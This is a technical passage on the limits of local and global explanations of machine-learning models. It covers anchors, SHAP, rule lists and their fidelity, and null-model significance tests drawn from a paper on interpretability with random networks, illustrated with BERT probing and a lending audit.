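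An anchor is a single rule that explains one decision, and whether it is informative depends on whether it has exceptions. Suppose the rule is "owns a home, so yes" and it holds for 98% of homeowners. If the inputs are continuous numbers and the model may be a tree of any depth, this rule is uninformative. For any labels assigned to a finite set of homeowners, some tree matches them all by enclosing each homeowner in a separate region, and the regions are so small that the tree can still output yes for exactly 98% of homeowners. A rule without exceptions is informative because it excludes every tree that outputs no for a noticeable share of homeowners. A rule with exceptions also becomes informative if the tree's depth has a known limit and n is large enough, because a shallow tree can't isolate so many inputs.

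The paper proves similar results for other methods that explain single decisions, including SHAP. It concludes that such explanations are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

Their theorems don't cover lists that describe a whole model, but the argument about exceptions seems to carry over, because a list with 95% fidelity resembles an imperfect anchor whose region contains every input. A deep tree can agree with the list on exactly 95% of the distribution and still match any finite set of random labels within tiny regions. The list would therefore also be uninformative by this definition.

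The list could fail this definition and still describe typical cases reliably, because it predicts the model's output on a fresh random input with 95% probability. The definition requires an explanation to restrict the model's possible outputs on a finite sample, while fidelity measures how often a prediction is right.

The negative argument also depends on a vast number of possible inputs. The gender bias study had only 360 sentences, so a model that agrees with a tree on 95% of them can differ from it on at most 18. Random labels on 100 of those sentences would differ from the tree's on about 50, so the tree does rule out most ways of labelling them.

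An individual rule without exceptions is a perfect anchor for every input it decides, so it would be informative however complex the model is. But sampling can't prove that a rule has no exceptions. After a million agreements in a row, the exception rate could still be about three in a million. The analyst would have to check every input, derive the rule from the model's weights, or rely on the developer's word.

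### Comparing with random models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should also test their explanation methods on systems that have nothing to explain. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis at the time found activity that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Several methods for interpreting neural networks likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

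The proposed test applies the same method to B null models, such as randomly initialized copies of the network. It counts how many explanations fit their null model at least as well as the original explanation fits the real one. The p-value is

(1 + that count) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%.

One experiment used linear probes on BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain such information, since much of it is already present in the representations of single words.

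An analyst can adapt the test to rule lists by fitting a five-rule list to each of 20 random networks and comparing their fidelities on fresh inputs. This requires knowing the architecture but takes no further queries to the black box. The analyst can also shuffle the model's outputs among the sampled inputs and refit the list, which takes less computation. Shuffled outputs have no connection to the attributes, so on average no list can beat the better constant answer on fresh shuffled data. Shuffling therefore adds little to a comparison of the list's fidelity with that of a constant answer.

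The paper also warns that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, and that researchers should then report all of them instead of picking one. More samples of the same kind won't distinguish between them, but more varied queries can. For example, changing only the district separates its effect from that of income.

A list can have 95% fidelity to the trained network even if it fits random networks just as well. Its fit is then no evidence of anything the network learned in training. That matters to a researcher who wants to know what the network learned, but an auditor can still use the list to predict the lender's decisions.
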